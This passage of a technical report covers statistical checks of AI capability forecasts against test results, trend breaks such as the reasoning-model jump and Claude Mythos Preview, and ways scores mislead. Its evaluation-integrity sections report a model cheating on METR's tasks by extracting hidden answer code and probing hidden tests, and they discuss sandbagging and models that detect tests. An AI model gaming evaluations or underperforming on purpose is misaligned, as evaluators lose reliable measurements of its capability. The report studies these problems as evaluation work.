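The limit depends only on the distance between true capability and the forecast, in units of the prior's standard deviation, because the test error has dropped out. It is 0.00006 if true capability is 8, and 0.012 if true capability is exactly at the threshold of 5. In the running example, a large enough test would therefore show every crossing of the threshold to be a conflict.

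That depends on the prior being narrow. With a prior standard deviation of 4, a model exactly at the threshold would give a limiting p-value of 0.21, and no amount of testing would produce a flag. A flat prior on a success rate can never conflict with the outcome of a fixed number of attempts, because it makes every number of successes equally likely. The check measures only how surprising a result is to someone who holds the prior. When the prior is wide, the judgment of whether the model is dangerous rests on the test result.

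### Other ways of making the comparison

To measure how far the data have moved the evaluator's beliefs, Nott and colleagues calculate a divergence from the prior to the posterior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. They compare it with the divergences that data from the prior predictive distribution would produce. In the running example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.13 for a result of 1 and 2.1 for a result of 8. When all the distributions are normal, the divergence depends only on the squared gap between result and forecast, so the p-value is the same as before.

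The two methods can disagree elsewhere because the height-based p-value depends on the scale of the statistic. A time horizon in minutes and its logarithm contain the same information, but their predictive densities have different shapes, so the same test result can look more surprising on one scale than on the other. The divergence avoids this problem, and so does a one-sided tail probability for a single score, since taking logarithms does not change which results are higher than the observed one.

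Another approach is to choose in advance how the prior might be wrong. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, embed the prior in a larger family with an extra parameter γ, where γ₀ gives back the original. Their statistic is the slope

S(y) = d/dγ log p(y | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

The check measures how quickly the observed result would become more probable if the prior started to change in a chosen direction. For one normal score and a family of priors with different widths, this again gives the standard p-value. In more complicated problems, the choice of family matters. The paper tries two families on a problem from quantum physics and finds that each check works best on the kind of conflict its family describes. For example, an evaluator with scores for several new AI models could use one family of priors that makes the trend steeper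 and another that lets models scatter more widely around it. The check based on a steeper trend would give more weight to the latest models, where the gap from the predicted trend should be largest.

When a forecast comes from a fitted line, the evaluator should fit the line to the earlier models only, then compare its prediction with the newest model's result. Including the newest model would shift the line towards that result and make the gap look smaller. For example, if fourteen models are evenly spaced in time, adding the newest to a straight-line fit moves the end of the line about a quarter of the way towards its result, so a gap of 8 points would look like one of 5.9.

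*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) generalizes this comparison to models that combine many sources of data. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the analyst estimates a quantity twice, once from its own data and once from everything else, and tests whether the difference could be zero. In the running example, the two estimates are 8 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 2, and the p-value is again 0.005. Yang and colleagues caution that the method is easy to interpret only when both distributions are symmetric with a single peak. Repeated refitting can also be slow for large models, though it is quick for a trend line.

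For a single normally distributed score, the choice between these methods hardly matters. None of them can compensate for the noise in a test, because they all use the same result and standard error.

### When an evaluator runs many checks

A developer that checks five models in twelve domains runs sixty checks. With a cut-off of 5%, it should expect about three false flags even if every forecast is sound. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 95%.

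The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the cut-off by the number of checks. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but in the running example a two-sided check would then flag a high result only if it was more than about 9.5 points above the forecast. The result of 8, which is 93% likely to be a crossing based on the test alone, would not be flagged. This makes the correction a poor choice for safety testing if investigating a flag takes a few days and missing a crossing could be far worse. It is usually better to keep the 5% cut-off, report the number of checks and expect some flags to be false.

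Checks on one model are also likely to be related, since a general improvement can raise its scores in every domain. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, extend the leave-out comparison to simultaneous tests of many possible conflicts. Yang and colleagues describe a way of combining related p-values into one, the half-Cauchy combination test, which averages a transformed version of them:

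T = Σ wⱼ cot(π pⱼ / 2)

The weights wⱼ add up to one, and a large T indicates a conflict. Suppose a new model scores somewhat above the forecast in all twelve domains, with p = 0.04 in each. Bonferroni's method multiplies 0.04 by twelve, and the resulting 0.48 is not unusual. The combined test gives a p-value of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, depending on how closely the checks are related, so it preserves the evidence of a broad rise. The evaluator still needs the separate results to see which domain to worry about.

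### What to do after a flag

A flag justifies an investigation, but it does not justify discarding the prior automatically, because it does not show that the trend has broken. The result may be one of the expected false flags, or the test may have inflated the score. An evaluator who discarded the prior after every flag would trust the test most when its results were most surprising.

The cause of a conflict determines what the evaluator should do with the prior. Nott and colleagues, writing about prior expansions, give the example of a prior based on an earlier experiment. After finding a conflict, the analysts discover that the earlier data were misreported and build a new prior from the corrected figures. Although the new data prompted the correction, it would have been right whatever those data showed. The equivalent in capability testing would be finding that weak test set-ups had lowered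 earlier models' scores, making the forecast too low from the start.

If no cause turns up, an evaluator who planned ahead can still avoid making up a new prior to suit the result. Nott and colleagues describe a proposal by Evans and Jang in which the analyst fixes a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing any data, then moves through them until the conflict disappears. In the running example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 2 to about 2.5 would halve the number of flags among models that follow the forecast, but the result of 8 would still conflict with the prior. That conflict disappears at a standard deviation of about 3.6, where the crossing probability is 0.73 instead of 0.24.

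Evans and Jang argue that an analyst who finds a conflict should report it, even when it is unclear what to do next. For a threshold assessment, that means publishing the p-value and the crossing probabilities with and without the trend prior while the investigation continues. The analyst should report the conflict even if the test is so precise that the prior no longer affects the answer. As Nott and colleagues point out, the conflict may reveal a mistake in how the analyst understood the problem, and an analyst who doesn't correct that mistake will repeat it in the forecast for the next model.

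## How capability trends have broken

How the trend broke determines whether a forecast that failed for one model will also fail for the next. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which capability keeps growing at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. An apparent jump may also not be a break at all, because some metrics turn a gradual improvement in capability into a sudden rise in the score.

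### Why one model cannot tell a jump from a new slope

If the old trend is the line a + bt and the break comes at time T, later models lie at

θ = a + bt + δ + γ(t − T)

where δ is the size of the jump and γ is the change in slope. In a pure level shift γ is zero, and in a pure slope change δ is zero. A trend can also break in both ways at once.

A single new model gives the evaluator one number, the gap between the model's score and the old trend line. That gap equals δ + γ(t − T), the jump plus the extra growth since the break. The evaluator therefore has one equation with two unknowns, δ and γ, or three if the break date T is also unknown. Suppose the score of 8 in the running example is accurate and the trend broke six months earlier. The score could reflect a jump of 8 points, extra growth of 16 points a year with no jump, or a jump of 4 points plus extra growth of 8 points a year. If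 the trend broke only one month earlier, explaining the score without a jump would require extra growth of 96 points a year.

Whether the break is a level shift or a slope change doesn't affect the threshold decision about this model, which is 8 points above the forecast either way. It matters for future models, because a year later a typical model would still be 8 points above the old trend line after a level shift, but 24 points above it after a slope change.

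A second model released three months after the first gives only weak evidence about whether the break is a level shift or a slope change. A level shift predicts a gap of 8 points, and a slope change predicts 12. Each test has a standard error of 2, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of 2.83, and the 4 points between the predictions are only 1.4 times that. Real differences between models make the two explanations even harder to distinguish. After six months the predictions differ by 8 points, and the evaluator has a reasonable chance of telling them apart.

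### Apparent jumps and the dispute over emergence

The best-known argument about apparent jumps concerned "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models scored near chance while much larger ones did well. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating the small models' scores.

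*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in capability often came from the metric. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. With metrics that give partial credit, the same models usually improved smoothly.

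The arithmetic is simple. If a task has L steps and a model completes each one with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

q^L

For a task of 32 steps, like AISI's simulated network attack, raising q, the success rate per step, from 0.90 to 0.96 raises the completion rate from 3% to 27%. AISI's results follow a similar pattern, although real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack but got through 28 steps in its best attempt. The early Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, a large jump from zero, but was only slightly ahead of the trend in the average number of steps completed.

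Later work found that the choice of metric explains many sudden rises, but not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until text prediction reached a certain level, even under continuous metrics. Some of the researchers who had attributed sudden rises to the metric also found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to each wrong answer.

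An apparent jump can still matter when a threshold concerns completed attacks. A rise in the completion rate from 3% to 27% is a real increase in danger, even though the underlying skill improved gradually. The evaluator can anticipate such a jump by forecasting the success rate per step, which changes more smoothly, and converting that forecast into a completion rate.

### The reasoning-model break

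The clearest break in general capability came with reasoning models in late 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the non-reasoning models that set records on the ECI, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

The trend both jumped and steepened. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. That 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of growth at the old rate. The line for reasoning models also rises almost 8 points a year faster, so after a little over seven months the steeper slope had added another 4.7 points.

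An evaluator might not have noticed the break until the full o1 model came out in December 2024. Epoch AI's 90% prediction band for the non-reasoning line runs from about 127 to 138 in mid-September 2024, and o1-mini's score of 136.6 falls inside it. The full o1 model scored 142.7, above the band's December upper limit of about 139.

Five of the ten records behind the non-reasoning line came after o1-mini, which makes o1-mini look less surprising than it would have been at the time. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to the five earlier records in Epoch AI's table rises by only 2.3 points a year and predicts 129.2 for o1-mini's release date, with a 90% interval of 125.6 to 132.8. o1-mini clearly conflicts with this forecast, with a p-value below 0.02. The calculation ignores uncertainty in the index scores, and the ECI did not exist in 2024, so it only illustrates the problem. But estimates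 of how often trends break should compare each model with a line fitted only to earlier models, because models released after a break pull the line up and make the break harder to see.

### Comparing lines with curves

Faster growth can be described by two straight lines with a break between them, but capability might instead have been accelerating all along, with no particular break date. Epoch AI's comparison of eight candidates included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a version in which the fitting procedure determined whether to include a break. The other five were smooth accelerating curves, from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

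Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later models, refitting each curve every time it added a model. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was prediction error over the following six months. Epoch AI also tested how firm the ranking was by removing individual models and checking whether a different curve then ranked first.

The pair of separate lines did best on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, but several of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a single straight line with the old slope, but weak evidence about future growth. Two lines imply that growth will continue at 14 points a year, whereas an accelerating curve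 implies that it will soon be faster.

The pair of lines also relies on hindsight, because drawing it requires knowing which models to count as reasoning models, and no forecaster knew that in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clean. Over the same few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and let models use more computation when answering.

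On the fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before the break, which may be too little to reveal one. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. A break on the ECI therefore doesn't guarantee a break in other abilities, such as planning a biological experiment, and evaluators should be careful about applying a new slope from one domain to another.

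The estimated date of a break can depend on the form of the model, as an earlier analysis by Epoch AI shows. Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to 17 record-setting models released up to December 2025. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The two-segment model scored better than a single line on the AIC and the BIC, two common criteria that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two-segment model scored better about 90% of the time on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC.

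The fitted break in April 2024 comes five months before the first reasoning model. Much of this gap probably comes from requiring the segments to meet, which rules out a jump. If the data do contain a jump, the steeper segment has to start early enough to reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. An evaluator who allows only slope changes can therefore misdate the break and look for its cause in the wrong period.

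Since September 2024, the industry's record ECI scores have stayed close to the steeper line. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above it.

### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own index

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family above its Opus models, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work. It announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. In the Opus 4.7 system card (2026), Anthropic compares both models with a line through eight earlier ones, the last of which is Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 is only about 1.0 point above it, which is within the error bars.

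If the forecast and the test were as uncertain as in the running example, Mythos Preview's gap of 5.8 would give a two-sided p-value of 0.04, and the check would flag it. Opus 4.7's gap of 1.0 would give a p-value of 0.72, and it would pass.

The system card for Mythos Preview (2026) also estimates how much growth sped up, but the estimate depends heavily on where Anthropic places the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Only one record-setting model comes after the later break, so the new slope is the gap between two models divided by the short time between them, and the higher ratio is not stronger evidence of acceleration.

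Opus 4.7 does little to show whether the trend jumped once or became steeper. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance Anthropic's frontier, and the company left it out of the slope calculation. Its score near the old line is consistent with a one-time jump that came with a larger model, while the smaller Opus models kept improving at the old rate. It is also consistent with a frontier that had started to climb faster while the Opus family lagged behind. Evaluators in April 2026 had good reason to forecast the two families separately, because the old line still worked well for Opus.

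The size of the surprise also depends on whose models supply the trend. *How good is Mythos?* used the benchmarks that Anthropic had reported to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public ECI, and compared it with models from all developers. The estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Swapping in benchmarks judged better raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's score to the public scale, with help from a Claude model, and got a less striking result than Anthropic's. His conversion deserves less weight because at least one older score in his graph does not match the published figure.

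These readings are compatible with Anthropic's because its models had been behind. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 5 points below the industry's line on Epoch AI's index, and a company that catches up with its rivals breaks from its own trend while staying within theirs. A prior based on Anthropic's models would have conflicted with Mythos Preview's result, while one based on the industry's records would have come close to predicting it. However, the comparison dates Mythos Preview by its announcement and other models by their general release, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it would if all were dated the same way.

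### Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities

A model that is modestly ahead of trend in general capability can be further ahead in the domain that a threshold concerns. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI method. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI's May 2026 post on autonomous cyber capability also reported results above the earlier trend on AISI's own cyber tasks.

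The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new benchmarks of this skill (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), AISI's simulated networks, and a set of financial programs with known flaws.

Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and the evidence for a jump there is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also launched a programme with up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their own software, so the partners may have found more only because they searched more. In the code of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the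 model did better than earlier tools. The number of discoveries depends on effort as well as capability, so an evaluator who treats it as a measure of capability alone will mistake a jump in spending for a break in the trend.

*How good is Mythos?*, by contrast, fitted a separate trend to each cyber benchmark and found that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly as predicted on both CyberGym and CTI-REALM. CyberGym asks models to reproduce known software flaws, and CTI-REALM, from Microsoft, asks them to write rules that detect attacks. Pooling the available cyber tests, the paper estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. The 90th-percentile estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead.

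Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI, writing a month later, suspected that CyberGym had almost no room left for higher scores, and its CTI-REALM figure came from an early version of Mythos Preview. CTI-REALM also measures defence, which may not improve at the same rate as attack. The harder exploit benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview clearly outperformed GPT-5.5, came out after the first comparisons. Epoch AI's reading is therefore better supported for exploit development, although an interval of 3 to 13 months is much stronger evidence of the direction of the surprise than of its size. The trend may well have held for the other skills.

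### METR's estimate and a milder alternative

By November 2026, there were more models to help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

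The estimate includes three then-unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's overall judgment allows for a wider range than its statistical interval. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate wider progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

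Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These figures rest on only three models and cannot show whether the extra growth came as a jump or as a steeper slope.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos Preview and no other change. If that were the only change, later models would stay a constant distance above the old trend line. According to the commentary, the unreleased models rule this out.

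A jump combined with a smaller slope change is still possible. dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines and posted the results on the forum LessWrong, in *dprkay's Shortform*. With a jump at Mythos Preview, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points well. The ratio becomes 1.69 if the acceleration starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow for the time researchers need to put a new model to use. Without a jump, the line has to be steeper to reach the same scores.

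The argument for including a jump is that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at almost the same time. METR's main counterargument would be its confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But dprkay notes that this may apply only to the slope, in which case one unusually large model could still have caused a jump. Recent Opus models have also improved by almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos family's 27 to 29, and would soon overtake the Mythos family at that rate. One possible explanation is that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the output of Mythos models, a temporary boost that would look like a lasting slope on a trend line. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large.

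Outsiders cannot currently resolve this because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check.

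### The cost of an outdated slope

An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute to forecast the next model. Suppose growth before the break was 14.8 points a year, which is within the range of Anthropic's estimates. If growth is now 1.9 times as fast, a forecast that starts from the latest model and keeps the old slope will be 6.7 points too low after six months. If it is 1.63 times as fast, the forecast will be 4.7 points too low. Forecasts using the two new slopes would differ by only 2 points, the standard error of a single test in the running example, so choosing the wrong new slope is a much smaller mistake than keeping the old one.

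If growth has doubled to 29.6 points a year, the forecast is 7.4 points too low after six months. In the running example, a model that follows the new trend would be 2.4 points above the threshold. Given a typical test result, 7.4 points above the forecast, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.88 based on the test alone, but only 0.18 when the test is combined with the outdated prior.

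A slope change is also harder to catch early than a jump of the same eventual size, because the gap starts small. The table shows how often a two-sided check at the 5% level would flag a model on the new trend, using the prior and test error from the running example.

| Months since growth doubled | Forecast too low by | Chance that the check flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 points | 26% |
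| 6 | 7.4 points | 74% |
| 9 | 11.1 points | 98% |

Starting each forecast from the predecessor's score helps after a level shift but not after a slope increase. After a level shift, the first model above the old line raises the starting point, and the next forecast is about right again. After a slope increase, every forecast is too low by the extra growth since the last release. If releases are three months apart and growth has doubled, each forecast is 3.7 points too low, and a check would fail to flag the error about three times in four. The evaluator should therefore record every gap, including those too small to flag, because repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the slope is outdated.

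## When the test, not the trend, is wrong

A series of scores above the forecast can also mean that the test has begun to overstate capability, so the evaluator has to check how those scores came about.

An error that affects every model equally causes no conflict, because the trend prior is built from scores with the same error. METR's time horizons, for example, depend on how long people take to complete each task. METR treats those times as exact, although some are based on only a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The forecast and the new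 result would therefore be wrong by about the same factor and would still agree. An error can cause a false conflict only if it is new with the latest model or has grown since the earlier ones.

### Leaked answers

Answers that leaked into the training data may have inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 of them and reported in February 2026 that 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

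*How good is Mythos?* calculates that the highest fair score is 83.6% if no model can fairly solve those 82 problems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. It may have guessed some of the missing details, or it may have already seen them in the original solutions.

That score was ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend, partly because the trend line was too flat. The faulty problems had probably kept scores from rising much for nearly a year, even as models became much more useful for real programming. This lowered the forecast and made the new score look more surprising.

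Anthropic maintains that memorisation is not the main reason for the improvement. It had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution. The median estimate was 35% for SWE-bench Verified and 42% for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built to make leaks less likely. Either SWE-bench Pro has leaked more than expected or the judge is unreliable. An unreliable judge would be a serious problem, because any memorised solutions it missed would stay in the score and make the improvement look real. *How good is Mythos?* suggests checking more directly by giving the model only the problem description, without the code, and asking it to explain the solution.

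### Cheating on the test

A model can also pass a task without solving it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

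The model's 50% time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, changing only the scoring rule can move the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

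Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Four months of growth on the trend gives a rough forecast of 24 hours for June. The first two intervals in the table include that figure. The results clearly conflict with the trend only if the cheating attempts count as successes.

None of these rules gives a good measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Even 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating METR failed to detect still counts as success.

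For a cybersecurity threshold, cheating on the test is also evidence of capability, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking. An evaluator who marks those attempts as failures should still record them as evidence of hacking ability.

### Scores that depend on the harness

A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages its memory and tools. METR believes, for instance, that the prompts in its agent software and the wording of its task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose the forecast in the running example is based on scores from a standard harness, and the new model scores 1 with that harness but 6 with one that manages the model's memory better.

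The result of 1 is ordinary, while the result of 6 gives p = 0.034, low enough to flag a possible conflict with the forecast. An evaluator who compared the 6 with the forecast would mistake the gain from better software for a jump in the model's capability.

The higher score matters more for a threshold decision because it is closer to true capability, and here it is above the threshold of 5. An evaluator therefore needs the standard set-up to check the trend and the best available set-up to judge the danger. If the evaluator uses one set-up for both, one of the judgments will probably be wrong.

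### How a conflict goes missing

A test that understates capability can hide a break in the trend. Suppose the model in the running example has a true capability of 8, but a poor set-up lowers its score to 3. The check gives p = 0.29, so the evaluator sees no conflict, and the crossing probability is 0.7%. The forecast and the test seem to agree, even though the model's true capability is three points above the threshold.

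Something similar happened with Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, which some people judged to be no better than GPT-5.5's. Epoch AI found two reasons for this impression, one of which was that some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint. That checkpoint really was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. In AISI's harder network simulation, "Cooling Tower", the early checkpoint had no reported success, while the April version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

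The other reason was saturation, with scores too close to the maximum for a better model to stand out. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this benchmark as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspected it was nearly saturated because of how it is scored. Frontier models can crash the target programs more than 95% of the time, but a crash counts only if the model uses the specified flaw, and the prompt doesn't make this clear. The missing 17 points may therefore be due more to unclear instructions than to limits in the models' abilities.

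A score at the ceiling is a lower bound, and the likelihood should treat it as one. Suppose the test in the running example cannot return more than 4. A one-sided check flags only scores above about 4.7, so it could never flag this test. An evaluator who treats a 4 as an ordinary measurement gets a crossing probability of 1.7%. But the 4 shows only that the score would have been 4 or higher without the ceiling, which has the probability

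P(score at ceiling | θ) = Φ((θ − 4) / 2)

With this likelihood, the crossing probability is about 6%, enough to require safeguards under a 5% rule.

Saturation can also make it impossible to tell whether a high estimate is real. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left to show its upper limit, and the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artefact.

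Filling in missing results with assumptions doesn't solve this problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning first. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. To fit a curve, the paper added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The paper presents the result as a rough estimate, and the upper end of that estimate depends heavily on the assumed zeros.

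Weak elicitation, a set-up that fails to draw out what a model can do, also hides conflicts when scores are below the test's ceiling. An evaluator who ran only the standard harness in the example above would see a score of 1 and never learn that the model could reach 6. It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens or in money. On AISI's network test, *How good is Mythos?* found GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview when both used the same number of tokens. GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token, so it might have done better than Mythos Preview if both had been given the same amount of money.

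Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be harder to detect. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities. According to METR's *Notes*, researchers studied 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises a capability test could hold back on it, but this finding doesn't show that any model has done so. If one did, adding similar tasks would not help, because it could hold back on those too.

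### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new capability results that METR published in November 2026. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

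Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks leave more room for scores to rise, but they are harder to score reliably. It is harder to find people who can complete longer tasks and be timed, and the value of an evaluation design is a matter of opinion. A trend fitted to automatically scored coding tasks is also not a sound basis for forecasting performance on this kind of work, so a poor result would not contradict the trend. An excellent coding score would not show that the model has good judgment.

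### An order of diagnosis

When a score is much higher than the forecast, the evaluator can start with the easiest checks and move on to those that require new tests.

| Step | Points to the trend | Points to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the checkpoint and set-up | Same set-up as for earlier models, and the right version | Wrong version, better tools or a larger budget |
| Read transcripts | The model works its way to the answers | Exploits, or details that the task never supplied |
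| Rerun on fresh items | The score stays high | The score falls back to the forecast |
| Compare independent tests of the same skill | Other tests also show a jump | Only the original test shows one |
| Test at a higher difficulty | The model keeps beating the forecast | The advantage disappears |

If the harness has changed, the evaluator should run an older model with the new harness. If the older model gains as much as the new one, the harness explains the difference in results, and the forecast needs the same correction. If only the new model gains, it can use the harness in a way the older model cannot, which is a real difference in capability.

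Transcripts are also useful when a score is low or ordinary. Attempts that end in tool errors, time-outs or the model giving up early suggest that the test understates the model's ability. However, a transcript may not reveal memorisation, because a remembered solution can look like one the model worked out quickly.

Fresh items address that problem, but a lower score on them does not prove a leak. In the running example, suppose the first score is 8. If the test is sound and the trend holds, the evaluator should expect about 4 on an equally large fresh set, because part of the first result was probably luck. A second score near 8 would suggest a real jump and one near 0 would suggest leaked answers, while a score near 4 would leave the question open. In a reassuring precedent, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a revised set of tasks and new testing software. The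 new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals, although those intervals are wide.

Independent tests of the same skill can have very different units, so an evaluator should compare each with its own past results. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on capability indices were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some gap was to be expected, because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular field can finish a task much faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This finding is more relevant to a trend, because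 a difference in units would not explain it.

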